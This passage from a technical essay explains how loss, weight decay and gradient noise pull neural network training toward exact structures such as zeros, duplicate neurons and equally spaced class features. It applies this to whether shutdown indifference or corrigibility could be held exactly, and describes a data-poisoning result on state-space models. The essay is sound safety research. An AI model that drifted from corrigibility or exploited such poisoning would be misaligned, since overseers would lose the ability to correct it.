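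Now suppose zero is an invariant set of a loss L with one parameter. Close to zero, the slope of the loss is about L''(0)θ, so the growth rate μ is −L''(0). Let D(θ) be half the variance that gradient noise adds per unit of training time. It must vanish at zero, or the noise would carry the run out of the invariant set, and near zero it is about ½D''(0)θ². This makes ζ² equal to D''(0), and zero attracts when

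L''(0) + ½D''(0) > 0.

If the left side is negative, zero does not attract. The first term is the curvature of the loss and may be negative. The second is never negative and grows with the ratio of step size to batch size. In the example with curvatures −6 and 5, the condition requires this ratio to exceed 0.033. With a step size of 0.1, that allows batches of up to three examples, which agrees with the direct calculation.

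Here, "attracts" means that a run that starts close enough to the set stays close with high probability. The condition does not show how often training gets that close. For more than one parameter, Chen and colleagues give a sufficient condition but not a necessary one.

Attraction of this kind can raise the training loss. Chen and colleagues simulated the loss ¼(θ² − 1.5)², which is zero at its two minima, near 1.22 and −1.22, and 0.56 at the peak between them. Under the condition, the peak should attract the runs once ζ exceeds √3, or about 1.73. The runs settled around the minima when ζ was 0.1 and collapsed onto the peak when it was 2.5. Across 50 noise levels, with 10,000 runs each, the change came abruptly at the predicted level.

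This also means that the theorem about avoiding strict saddles does not apply to SGD with a fixed step size. In that theorem, every step uses the same loss, so a direction that curves downward always moves the run away from the saddle. SGD uses a different loss at each step, and the same direction can curve upward for some batches and downward for others.

### Singular values that noise keeps at zero

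Gradient noise can make the temporary low rank from a small initialization last. In a simplified model of a two-layer linear network, Chen and colleagues add noise to the equation for a singular value. The singular value collapses to zero whenever its target σ is below ηζ²/2, where η is the step size and ζ now measures the noise in the gradient. Training then never learns the value, even though learning it would reduce the training loss. Without noise, a small initialization would only delay learning it.

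A network can do better on new data when its small singular values are drawn to zero, because small singular values in the training data often reflect errors in the labels. Chen and colleagues tested this with a 64×64 matrix of rank 8 as the true rule and 1,024 training examples with noisy outputs. They trained for 50,000 steps with a large step size, then for 10,000 with a step size one-tenth as large, and averaged the results over 256 runs. Noisier training gave lower error on new data. After the step size was reduced, zero stopped attracting some of the singular values, but those that had come closest to zero took longest to grow back, so by the end the network had learned mainly the stronger ones.

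### Duplicate neurons in image classifiers

Chen and colleagues also looked for collapse in two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They replaced ReLU with GELU because ReLU has further symmetries that would complicate the count. They counted a neuron as vanishing if its incoming and outgoing weights were below 10 percent of the largest norm in its layer. They counted two neurons as identical if their weights differed by less than 10 percent of their norms. After 100,000 steps for VGG-16 and a million for ResNet-18, several layers contained large clusters of nearly identical neurons. Neurons with similar incoming weights also had similar outgoing weights, as the theory predicts for duplicates.

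Larger step sizes usually left fewer independent neurons. In another test, the researchers trained with a step size of 0.1 for 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps before reducing it to 0.01. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by step 10,000, but the runs that spent longer at 0.1 had fewer independent neurons at the time of the reduction and higher test accuracy after it.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of gradient noise, because all the runs used weight decay of 0.0005, which also pulls neurons toward zero and toward each other. In theory, batch size should matter as much as step size, but its effects were irregular. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because SGD in practice draws examples without replacement and because they randomly altered the images during training. With a 10 percent cut-off, we also cannot tell whether two neurons are approaching exact equality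 or only ending up similar.

### Removing the symmetry

Ziyin ran smaller experiments without weight decay, so that only noise could produce the collapse. In one, SGD trained a linear regression with 200 weights for 100,000 steps, using one new, noisy example per step. With ordinary weights, SGD found no sparse solution at any step size. When each weight was a product of two factors, larger step sizes gave sparser solutions. The two models can represent the same functions, but only the second has a symmetry that makes zero an invariant set for each weight.

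In a second comparison, on low rank, Ziyin trained a product WU of two 200×200 matrices, and its rank fell as the gradient noise increased. When Ziyin trained (I + W)(I + U) instead, where I is the identity matrix, the product always kept full rank. Adding the identity removes the rotation symmetry, so Ziyin takes this as evidence that the symmetry causes the low rank.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because without weight decay, SGD on W takes the same steps as SGD on I + W. Training (I + W)(I + U) is therefore the same as training an ordinary product whose factors start near the identity, and the symmetry still holds for the shifted factors. The low-rank matrices are still invariant, but the run starts far from them. The result is consistent with an attractor that captures only runs that start nearby. Weight decay would change this, because it would pull W and U, rather than I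 + W and I + U, toward zero.

Two further experiments varied the weight decay. When Ziyin used weight decay to train a ResNet-18 to classify small images, neurons near the output formed blocks within which activity was almost the same. Such blocks rarely formed without it. In small transformers that had only attention layers, stronger weight decay lowered the rank of the query and key matrices, which determine where each position in the text or data attends. The two matrices in a layer lost rank together, as expected from the symmetry that links them. Training used Adam on the full dataset, so batch noise did not contribute to this effect.

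Invariant sets can also be harmful when the task changes. Ziyin trained a regression model in which each weight was a product of two factors on ten tasks in a row, and the number of weights with a vanishing gradient rose steadily. Adding weak random noise to every gradient reduced that number to the level of ordinary regression. Batch noise disappears on the invariant set because every example has the same symmetry, but the added noise persisted there and kept pushing weights off zero. Stochastic collapse therefore requires noise that fades near the invariant set, and a developer can prevent exact collapse by adding noise that doesn't fade.

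### Collapse without noise

ReLU networks that start with tiny weights can become simple in a similar way under gradient flow, without noise or weight decay. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer. While the weights are still too small to affect the output much, the incoming weights of most neurons turn toward a few directions that depend on the data. In the earlier studies the paper reviews, there are usually only one or two of these directions. ReLU neurons that point in the same direction compute multiples of the same function, so one neuron could replace them all. Other neurons become inactive on every training example, and their weights never change again.

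The alignment is approximate for starting weights of any finite size and becomes more precise as they shrink. It can also stop the network from fitting its data. Boursier and Flammarion construct a simple dataset on which a network with any number of neurons, trained from small starting weights, converges to a point where the gradient is zero but the loss is not. To fit the data, the network would need neurons pointing in directions where the early alignment has left none.

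## Exact equalities in trained classifiers

An agent is perfectly indifferent to shutdown when staying on and shutting down have equal utility. The closest precedent for such an equality comes from image classifiers, where training can make the internal representations of different classes equally long and equally far apart. Duplicate neurons are equal too, but because of a symmetry in the network's parameters, while equality between classes also depends on the data.

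### Neural collapse

The early layers of a classifier turn each image into a *feature vector*. The last layer has one weight vector per class, and the score for a class is the dot product of its weight vector with the feature vector. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied these vectors in networks that kept training long after they had fitted almost every training image. They found four changes, which they called *neural collapse*:

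- The feature vectors of each class gather at one point, the class centre.
- The centres, measured from their common average, become equally long and equally spaced, with the widest possible angle between every pair.
- Each class's weight vector lines up with its centre.
- The network ends up choosing the class with the nearest centre.

If K vectors of length 1 all have the same pairwise cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. This cannot be negative, so c is at least −1/(K − 1), which sets the widest possible angle between the vectors. Three vectors reach this limit at 120 degrees to one another, and four reach it by pointing from the center of a regular tetrahedron to its corners. For ten classes, the limit is −1/9, or about −0.11, an angle of about 96 degrees.

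Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, each with the same number of images per class. They used three standard architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and SGD with weight decay, and analysed the best run for each of the 21 combinations of dataset and architecture. During training, the centres' lengths approached equality and their pairwise cosines approached −1/(K − 1).

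The equalities were still approximate when training stopped. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the same set-up with a nine-layer ResNet and images of clothing. Under SGD, the spread within classes fell by 99.3 percent from its starting value, but the distance from equal spacing fell by only 63 percent, to 0.29, where zero is exact. Zhao and colleagues note that these measures usually level off above zero in runs of realistic length.

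An average cosine of −1/(K − 1) is not evidence of equal spacing. Abrahao (2026) proves in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that any K vectors have this average if they are equally long after their mean is subtracted. For example, four vectors pointing north, east, south and west have pairwise cosines of 0 or −1, which average −1/3. Four equally spaced vectors, pointing from the center of a regular tetrahedron to its corners, have the same average. Abrahao withdrew some of his earlier findings for this reason. The original measurements avoid the problem because they also included how much the cosines varied between pairs.

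The pattern is also specific to the training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet whose features collapsed on its training images did not show the same collapse on test images.

### Why equal spacing is optimal

In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021), Fang, He and colleagues proved that neural collapse is optimal in a simplified model. The model treats each training image's feature vector as a free variable, on the assumption that a large network could produce almost any features. It limits the average squared length of the features and of the weight vectors, as a stand-in for weight decay. The loss is cross-entropy, the extension of logistic loss to many classes.

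When all classes have the same number of images, the result follows from three observations:

1. For a given average of the wrong classes' scores, the loss on an image is lowest when those scores are all equal, because the exponential function is convex.
2. Let m be the gap between the correct score and the average wrong score. With equal wrong scores, the loss is log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)), which is also convex. For a given average gap, the total loss is therefore lowest when every image has the same gap.
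3. Within the length limits, the average gap is largest when each feature vector is the same multiple of its class's weight vector and the weight vectors sum to zero.

All three conditions can hold only if the weight vectors have equal lengths and equal angles between them. The third condition relies on balanced classes, so that every class contributes equally to the average gap.

Symmetry would not be enough without convexity. The loss θ⁴/4 − θ²/2 discussed earlier is symmetric about zero but has a local maximum there. The result also depends on using the Euclidean norm to limit the features. Fang and colleagues show that with other norms, neural collapse is no longer optimal for three or more classes.

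Gradient descent can also find the optimum in a closely related model with weight decay. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (Hong and Ling, 2023) shows that when the feature dimension exceeds the number of classes, every local minimum is global and all other critical points are strict saddles. Gradient descent almost always avoids strict saddles, so a run that converges should end at a global minimum.

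### Weight decay and the optimiser

Weight decay, as well as the loss, drives the weights toward collapse. Neural collapse requires the class weight vectors to sum to zero, but gradient descent on cross-entropy alone never changes their sum. For each image, the loss pushes the correct class's vector in one direction and the others in the opposite direction, and these pushes add up to zero. Weight decay shrinks the sum at every step, and Zhao and colleagues prove that the sum goes to zero exponentially under SGD.

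Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, upsets this cancellation. If the pushes on one coordinate of three weight vectors are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, they sum to zero, but their signs sum to −1. In the simplified model, Zhao and colleagues prove that with decoupled weight decay, as in AdamW, the sum of the weight vectors does not go to zero. With coupled decay, as in Adam, it does if the step size also falls to zero. Their results for the clothing images fit this account, with zero again meaning exact collapse:

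| Measure at the end of training | SGD | Adam | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread within classes | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Distance from equal spacing | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Mismatch between weights and centres | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Size of the summed weight vectors | 0.0002 | 0.34 | 5.33 |

AdamW can remove the exact zeros from factorised weights, and it also weakens these equalities. A low training loss would not reveal this weakening. Zhao and colleagues also compared two SGD runs with different momentum, which reached almost the same loss but differed considerably in how far they had collapsed.

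### Deep residual networks and transformers

A real network's features are not free variables, because the network has to compute them from the images, and weight decay penalises the weights that do so. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) prove that this penalty can approach zero as networks get deeper. In a residual network, each block adds a small change to its input. Suppose L blocks must together multiply a number by e^a. Each can multiply it by about 1 + a/L, using a weight of a/L. The sum of the squared weights is then a²/L, which goes to zero as L grows.

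Because the penalty for computing the features is almost zero, the best deep network comes close to the optimum of the simplified model. Súkeník and colleagues prove that, for balanced classes, every global optimum is approximately collapsed. Its distance from exact collapse shrinks at least as fast as 1/√L, up to logarithmic factors, where L is the number of blocks, so halving this bound takes about four times as many blocks. The result covers ResNets and transformers with one linear layer per block. With two linear layers per block, the penalty does not vanish in the same way, and the proof requires weaker weight decay in deeper networks.

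The theorem describes the best possible weights but does not show that training finds them. Súkeník and colleagues therefore trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks on images and film reviews, for 5,000 passes through the data. The deeper networks collapsed more completely, as predicted. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) notes that researchers still don't understand well what triggers the collapse during training. Even a perfect optimiser may not reach exact equality in a network of fixed depth, because the optimum itself can deviate slightly from it.

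### When classes have different sizes

A small imbalance between classes is enough to move the optimum. Suppose a classifier can divide a total of 2 between the gaps m₁ and m₂ of two classes, which have n₁ and n₂ training images. Let the loss be

n₁e^(−m₁) + n₂e^(−m₂).

The minimum is at m₁ − m₂ = ln(n₁/n₂). With 5,000 images in each class, the gaps m₁ and m₂ are equal, and gradient descent corrects any departure from equality. With 5,050 images in one class and 5,000 in the other, training converges just as reliably to gaps that differ by 0.01. With 5,000 images in one class and 50 in the other, the gaps are 3.3 and −1.3, so the classifier gets the rare class wrong.

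In the simplified model of a network, Hong and Ling prove that the images of each class still gather at one point when class sizes differ, but the angles between classes depend on those sizes. Classes of the same size remain equally spaced from one another because the loss is still symmetric between them. *How Label Imbalance Shapes Geometry* (2026) found a similar effect in networks that can give an image several labels, where the arrangement departed further from the balanced one as the imbalance increased.

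Some equalities hold even when classes differ in size. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, study features that cannot be negative, such as those after a ReLU. They prove that the class centres, measured from zero, are at right angles whatever the class sizes, and only their lengths vary. Vectors without negative entries cannot be more than 90 degrees apart, so a loss that pushes classes apart can hold them at exactly that limit.

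### Rare classes that merge

If the imbalance is large enough, the weight vectors of the rare classes become identical, which Fang and colleagues call *minority collapse*. The network then gives all the rare classes the same probability for every image. Hong and Ling calculated when this happens in the simplified model. Suppose there are k_A common classes and k_B rare ones, each rare class has n_B images, and λ is the strength of weight decay. The rare classes merge once the ratio of common to rare class sizes reaches

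(1/k_A) · (1/(λ√n_B) − k_B).

With five classes of each kind, 100 images per rare class and λ = 0.001, the rare classes merge at a ratio of 19. This equality is exact and holds over a range of ratios, much like a zero under an L1 penalty. The cause is similar too, because weight decay on both the features and the last layer acts as a penalty on the singular values of the score matrix, and can set the ones that would distinguish the rare classes to zero.

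Fang and colleagues predicted minority collapse from theory and then found it in VGG and ResNet classifiers. They also tested the extreme case, where the rare classes had no training images and the loss treated them identically. The lengths of those classes' weight vectors then varied by about 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ of their average. They were much closer to equal than the spacing between classes is in ordinary balanced datasets, perhaps because the classes in those datasets have the same number of images but are not equally similar to one another. For example, a shirt looks more like a coat than like a shoe.

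### Restoring the symmetry

A developer can give classes equal weight in the loss even when some have fewer images, for example by repeating the images of rare classes during training. Fang and colleagues prove that in the simplified model, repeating them often enough to equalise the class sizes makes all the angles equal again. In one test, five common clothing classes had 1,000 times as many images as five rare ones. Repeating the rare images raised a VGG network's accuracy on the rare classes from 20 to 57 percent. However, full equalisation never gave the best accuracy in their tests on these images.

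Another method averages the loss within each class first and then across classes. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, prove that the minimum of this loss has the full equal arrangement for any class sizes, as long as every class has at least one image. Their proof again treats features as free variables and fixes the lengths of the feature and weight vectors at 1.

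This is the clearest evidence that the equality comes from the symmetry of the loss, because changing only the class weights in the loss, with the same images in each class, moves the optimum back to equality. For shutdown, the counterpart would be a reward that treats short and long trajectories alike. But the class weights have to be exactly right. In the two-class example, a 1 percent error in their ratio would again leave a difference of 0.01 between the gaps.

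Hong and Ling also show that the arrangement approaches equal angles without reweighting if the dataset grows with the ratio of class sizes fixed and weight decay weakens in proportion. The example with 5,000 and 50 images shows why. If the total to be divided rises from 2 to 200, the gaps still differ by 4.6, but that is only 2.3 percent of the total. Their theorem's bound on the remaining inequality shrinks like 1/log N for N images, so halving the bound requires squaring N.

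### Language models

A language model is also a classifier, whose classes are the possible next *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, point out that language modelling meets none of the usual conditions for neural collapse. Their dataset of children's stories had 29,233 different tokens, and the number of examples per token varied widely, with an average of about 16,000 and a standard deviation of more than 32,000. The same text can also have several continuations. In the dataset, "Once upon a time" was followed by a comma only three-quarters of the time. And developers usually stop training language models long before the loss approaches zero.

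Exact equal spacing was also geometrically impossible. A d-dimensional space can hold at most d + 1 equally spaced directions of this kind, so the widest of Wu and Papyan's models, with 1,024 dimensions, could hold at most 1,025.

Wu and Papyan trained 230 small transformers on the stories and found only part of the pattern. Larger models and longer training reduced Wu and Papyan's measure of the spread within each token's class, and the models' predictions matched the nearest-centre rule more often. But the pairwise cosines varied more relative to their average as models grew, and the weight vectors did not line up with the class centres.

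Even the reduced spread may partly result from how they measured it. Doubling every feature vector would cut the measure to a quarter without changing how the vectors are arranged, and the class-centre vectors were longer in wider models. Abrahao found that the same kind of measure had produced a spurious trend with model size in his earlier work.

Abrahao found little collapse in 14 published language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using a measure that does not depend on the vectors' length. Variation between contexts with the same next token made up between 79 and 91 percent of the variation in the features in 13 of the models, and 69 percent in the other. Full collapse would make this share zero. There was no consistent trend with model size.

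Abrahao argues that the models need this variation. If the choice between similar tokens depends on the context, the features must carry information about the context, so they cannot all gather at one point. He proves a lower bound on the variation for groups of two tokens and conjectures one for larger groups.

Súkeník and colleagues likewise do not expect neural collapse when a model learns to predict text with many possible continuations, but they do expect it when a transformer learns to sort texts into a few balanced classes and each text has one correct label. The transformers they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative collapsed more completely as depth increased.

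## Why a structure attracts only if the loss or the optimiser favours it

Exact zeros, duplicate neurons and equally spaced classes come about in different ways, but each attracts training under the same two conditions:

- *Invariance:* an update made on the structure stays on it.
- *Correction:* small departures from the structure shrink on average.

Each update near a structure multiplies the run's distance from it by some factor. The distance shrinks in the long run if the average logarithm of that factor is negative, as in the earlier example of a weight that SGD shrank to zero.

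A structure can be invariant without being corrective, or corrective without being invariant. The peak of the loss θ⁴/4 − θ²/2 and, without weight decay, the line w₁ = w₂ are both invariant, but nothing corrects departures from them. Correction occurs without invariance if each step multiplies a weight by 0.8 and then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The multiplication shrinks the weight toward zero from any distance, but the noise keeps moving it away, so its typical distance from zero settles at about 0.017.

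Invariance can depend on more than the weights, because many optimisers carry other values from one step to the next. With momentum, two neurons with equal weights separate at the next step if their accumulated velocities differ. Adam stores running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, so Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, define Adam's invariant set for duplicate neurons as equal weights together with equal averages. In their theory, two nearly identical neurons with different averages are pulled toward a point slightly off exact equality. They tested their condition for the pull toward duplicates on pairs of neurons in a small transformer trained with AdamW on modular arithmetic. The condition held at 50 to 62 percent of the saved checkpoints, and sudden instabilities repeatedly restarted the approach, so the pull in that network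 was intermittent.

The architecture provides only a few invariant sets, which are sets that gradient flow never leaves, whatever the data and the loss function. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, prove that a typical linear model has none except the whole parameter space, and that in typical two-layer networks all such sets come from symmetries. For the network a₁e^(w₁x) + a₂e^(w₂x), the only ones besides the whole space are the set where the two neurons are equal and the set where they differ. No such network would keep a weight at 0.7 regardless of its training data, so a constraint like that has to come from the data, the loss or a penalty.

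### Five sources of correction

A *loss-favoured structure* is one that the loss, including any explicit penalty, rewards, so that departures from it raise the loss. An *optimiser-favoured structure* is one toward which the update rule, the gradient noise or the parameterisation draws training although the loss does not ask for it. The exact solutions described so far divide as follows:

| Source of the pull | Favoured by | Exact solution | What sets the exact value |
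|---|---|---|---|
| Data loss | Loss | w₁ + w₂ = 2; equally spaced classes | The labels; the class sizes |
| Explicit penalty | Loss | Zeros under an L1 penalty; minimum-norm fit under weight decay | The penalty; the penalty and the data |
| Parameterisation | Optimiser | Low-rank matrices from a small start | The number of factors and the data |
| Geometry of the update | Optimiser | Widest margin in a given norm | The norm and the data |
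| Gradient noise | Optimiser | Dead and duplicate neurons | The network's symmetries |

Two of these solutions meet the conditions only loosely. The set of low-rank matrices is invariant, but when training starts from small weights, the unneeded singular values end up small mainly because they began small. The maximum-margin direction is not invariant, because a run that starts in it can leave it and return only in the limit, as the weights grow.

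Coupled weight decay is part of the loss, while the decoupled weight decay in AdamW is part of the update rule.

Sources of attraction can also combine. For example, weight decay acts as an L1 penalty on a weight that the developer has split into two factors. Ziyin shows that the same happens at every mirror symmetry. Let s be the signed distance from the mirror. Reflection changes the sign of s but not the loss, so near the mirror the data loss depends on s only through z = s². The data loss has an ordinary slope in z, while the weight-decay term γs² becomes γ|z|, which has a kink at zero. The mirror therefore attracts as long as γ is larger than the rate at which the data loss falls as z increases. This is why a penalty that is smooth in the weights can hold an exact equality while the data vary within some range.

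A *neutral structure* is one that neither the loss nor the optimiser favours, so nothing corrects departures from it. Without weight decay, the minimum-norm fit in linear regression is neutral, and so is any particular sum of the biases before a softmax. A model can still have a neutral structure at the end of training if the developer put it there at the start and no update disturbs it.

### A parameter that is safe at only one value

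Suppose a model is safe only if a parameter b is exactly 2. If the loss on every training example is independent of b, the gradient for b is always zero and b stays at its initial value. A random initial value has zero probability of being exactly 2. If individual batches push b up or down and the pushes cancel only on average, b drifts. With random steps of about 0.001, b is typically about 1 away from its starting point after a million steps, even if it started at exactly 2.

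Weight decay makes this worse by pulling b toward 0, away from the safe value of 2. If it shrinks b by 0.1 percent per step, b falls from 2 to 0.74 after a thousand steps and to 0.00009 after ten thousand.

The developer could instead add a penalty centred on the safe value, λ(b − c)². If nothing else acts on b, the penalty makes c an attractor. But suppose that a larger b also improves performance, so that near c the data loss contains the term −gb, where g is the strength of the pull. The total is

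−gb + λ(b − c)².

Its slope is −g + 2λ(b − c), which is zero at

b = c + g/(2λ).

With g = 0.5 and λ = 1, training converges to 2.25.

A larger λ brings b closer to c but never makes them equal. To bring b within a millionth of c, λ would have to be 250,000. Gradient descent would then diverge unless the step size was below 1/250,000, and at that step size another parameter with the loss ½θ² would need about 170,000 steps to halve its distance from zero. A developer who knew g could center the penalty at 1.75 so that b settled at 2, but this would require the exact value of g. A 1 percent error in g would leave b off by 0.0025.

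With the penalty λ|b − c|, the total loss has slope −g − λ below c and −g + λ above it. If g is less than λ, the loss falls toward c from both sides, and its minimum is at exactly c. If g equals λ, the loss is flat just above c, so c is still a minimum, but there is no gradient to correct a small upward departure. If g is greater than λ, b moves upward until the pull from performance weakens. The developer can therefore put the minimum at c by setting λ above an upper limit on g, without knowing g exactly.

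As with other L1 penalties, proximal steps land b exactly on c, while ordinary gradient steps usually keep jumping across it.

The contrast between the two penalties holds far beyond this example. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) gives a short argument against smooth penalties. A penalty has its minimum wherever the requirement holds, so a smooth penalty has zero slope there. The total loss can then have a minimum at the desired solution only if the rest of the loss also has zero slope there, which in the example means g = 0.

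Abbasov (2026), in *The Unified Separation Condition*, states when a penalty of finite strength λ is enough. At every point just outside the permitted set, the penalty must fall in some direction at no less than a fixed rate a > 0. If the data loss changes by at most G per unit of distance, moving in that direction lowers the total loss whenever λa > G. The absolute value |b − c| meets this condition with a = 1, but the squared penalty fails because its slope approaches zero near c. For several equality constraints, *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) uses the sum of the absolute violations.

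Machine-learning developers often use neither kind of penalty and instead add a fixed multiple of the constrained quantity itself to the loss, a practice that *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) criticises. For b, the added term is μb, which has the same slope everywhere. Minimising the total −gb + μb then pushes b in one direction without limit unless μ equals g exactly, in which case every value of b gives the same total.

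Ramirez and colleagues instead let the training program adjust the coefficient μ. In one test, a classifier had to give one of two classes an average predicted probability of at least 70 percent. No fixed coefficient they tried brought the model to 70 percent, but an adjustable one did across a wide range of settings.

The developer can also bring b to c without knowing g, by keeping the squared penalty, adding the term μ(b − c), and increasing μ by a multiple of b − c after every step. While b is too high, μ grows, and it stops changing only when b equals c and μ has cancelled g. With both step sizes at 0.1 and λ = 1, the gap between b and c eventually shrinks by about 7 percent per step.

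Both remedies require a program that can measure b − c. That is easy for a single weight, but a requirement about behaviour has to be measured on data, and Ramirez and colleagues warn that a constraint that holds on the training data may not hold on new data. Without that measurement, b = c could attract only if the optimiser favoured that value. This is possible if c is zero, or if c is another parameter that is interchangeable with b in the network, but no optimiser bias described so far would favour the number 2.

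### One reason for many dimensions

Real structures usually involve more than one equality. Two neurons with 1,000 weights each are duplicates only if all 1,000 differences between their weights are zero. In 2020, the AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes and Rohin Shah and a commenter called Vaniver debated online whether a large number of dimensions makes an attractor implausible. They were discussing *corrigibility*, roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it. Paul Christiano had proposed that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes this as a basin in which almost-corrigible systems become truly corrigible as their creators modify them.

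Byrnes argued that when training or an algorithm's own learning changes the algorithm, we cannot expect it to keep a property without a positive reason. Byrnes accepted gradient descent on a loss that measures the property as one such reason, because training then reduces departures from the property along all of the billions of directions in which they could occur. But Byrnes knew of no way to write a loss for corrigibility, which depends partly on things that are hard to measure, such as the motive behind an action.

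Shah objected that a claim is not improbable merely because it combines many claims. For example, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that 1 + 1 is not 3, not 4, and so on. Vaniver replied that a single proof covers all of those cases, whereas someone who claims to have a unique username has to check everyone else's, and the claim becomes less plausible as the number of people grows. Vaniver thought attractors could be like the username, because each extra dimension is another way for the pull to point outward, unless the dimensions all behave alike, as they do under gravity but not in a random force field.

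Shah answered that a single reason can apply to every dimension, just as a single proof can apply to every number. Shah partly accepted that more dimensions make an attractor less plausible, but didn't accept that they make it implausible. There was little disagreement on the main point, because Shah also said that a network trained on an objective with no incentive for corrigibility would certainly not stay corrigible.

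Some simple mathematics supports both Vaniver and Shah. Suppose each direction independently has an even chance of pulling a run back toward the structure. The chance that all of them do is 1 in 1,024 for ten directions and about 1 in 10³⁰ for a hundred. A single penalty λr², where r is the distance from the structure, can make them all do so because it adds the same inward pull in every direction. It must be strong enough to outweigh the sharpest downward curvature in the rest of the loss. If the curvatures form a random symmetric N × N matrix whose entries have variance 1, the sharpest is about −2√N, so λ must exceed about √N, which grows from 10 for a hundred directions to 1,000 for a million.

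Gradient noise is more sensitive to the number of dimensions. Suppose the noise is independent and equally strong in each of k directions away from the structure, and that its size is ζ times the distance r. With no other pull, the average of log r changes at the rate

ζ²(k − 2)/2.

For one direction, the drift is −ζ²/2, the inward drift that made a single weight collapse. For two directions it is zero, and for three or more the distance grows, because sideways noise always increases the distance. At a distance of 1, a sideways step of 0.5 leads to a distance of 1.12, whichever way it goes. Ramachandran and Sra reach the same limit and conclude that beyond it, the loss or weight decay has to supply the correction.

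Gradient noise can be shared across directions. If one random factor multiplies every departure from the structure, the distance to it shrinks as fast in a thousand directions as in one. Chen and colleagues prove an intermediate case, in which a neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight collapses to zero if the noise added to its labels is large enough compared with the signal in the data. The neuron can depart from zero in two directions, but near zero the gradient noise multiplies the sum of the two weights by one random factor and their difference by another, so the sum and the difference each collapse as a single weight would.

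Vaniver doubted that the dimensions of a neural network are alike, because permuting the weights in a layer changes what the network does. This is true of individual weights, but swapping two whole neurons, with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes nothing. The reflection argument therefore establishes invariance for all the weights of a pair of duplicate neurons at once, however many there are, but correction needs a separate reason.

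### Properties that come along with others

A property can attract training without its own term in the loss if it follows from something the loss does favour. Suppose the task requires b + d = 5, where d is another parameter, and also requires d = 3. Training then brings b to 2, even if nobody intended it. If the data instead put d at 3.01, b converges to 1.99. If the task fixes only the sum, b = 2 is neutral again, and a run may just as well end with b at 1.9 and d at 3.1. Training therefore reliably produces an exact property in this way only if the property follows exactly from favoured ones.

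Byrnes and Shah disagreed about a less clear-cut case. Byrnes thought that training could keep an agent goal-directed because goal-directedness helps it accomplish goals, and a loss can measure whether it does. Shah replied that corrigibility similarly helps an agent be useful to its user. Either benefit could explain a strong tendency. But training would keep a property exact only if even a tiny departure from it lowered measured performance, since otherwise nothing would correct it.

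### When correct examples overturn a bias

An optimiser-favoured structure can disappear when the training data change, even if the new data are consistent with it. Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned*, proved this for a type of network that reads a sequence one number at a time and keeps a running state. In the simplest version, the state has d entries. At each step the model multiplies entry j by a trainable number a_j and adds the new input to every entry, and its final output is the sum of the entries. An input of 1 therefore contributes

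a₁ᵏ + a₂ᵏ + … + a_dᵏ

to the output k steps later. In the true rule, this contribution is exactly 1 after any number of steps. The model matches the rule if one of its multipliers is 1 and the others are 0, which is a low-rank solution.

Suppose there are eight multipliers and the only training example is a 1 followed by six zeros, with the correct output 1. Fitting this example requires only that the sixth powers of the multipliers add up to 1. Eight multipliers of about 0.71 satisfy this, but that model fails on sequences of other lengths. Gradient flow from a small start avoids this solution because each multiplier grows at a rate proportional to its fifth power, so the largest increases its lead. If one starts at 0.011 and the others at 0.010, the largest gets close to 1 while the others reach only 0.013.

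If we add a second example with its 1 in the next-to-last position, the correct output is again 1, so the multipliers themselves must add up to 1. The low-rank solution also fits this example perfectly, but the gradient from the new example pushes all the multipliers up at the same rate, however small they are, so the largest no longer has the same advantage.

Slutzky and colleagues prove that, from some small initial values, gradient flow finds a solution that works on longer sequences when it trains on one particular example, but not when a second example is added. The training loss goes to zero in both cases. One solution that fits both examples but fails on longer sequences has two multipliers near 0.89 and six near −0.13. Its response after eight steps is 0.79 instead of 1.

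In experiments that matched the theorem's assumptions, adding such examples raised the error on longer sequences about fortyfold, from 0.0013 to 0.050, where a model that always outputs zero scores 1. Slutzky and colleagues also tested a larger network on ordinary photographs, adding correctly labelled images with imperceptible noise to a training set of 45,000. With 500 altered images, accuracy on ten targeted test images fell from 70 to 10 percent, and in a run with 5,000 it fell from 90 to 0 percent.

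The theorem guarantees the failure only for a set of starting points that has positive volume but may be small, and modern networks of this type often do not start near zero. Still, it shows a weakness that a suitable penalty, such as L1, can avoid. In the sequence model, the loss never favoured low rank over other perfect fits, so when the optimiser's bias changed, nothing else kept the solution low-rank. Checking the labels or the training loss would not have revealed the problem.

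### Why simplicity is not enough

Simplicity makes a property a more likely result of training only if something in training pulls towards it, as weight decay pulls parameters towards zero. The number 2 is simpler than 2.0371, but if the loss does not depend on a parameter b, the gradient with respect to b is zero at both values.

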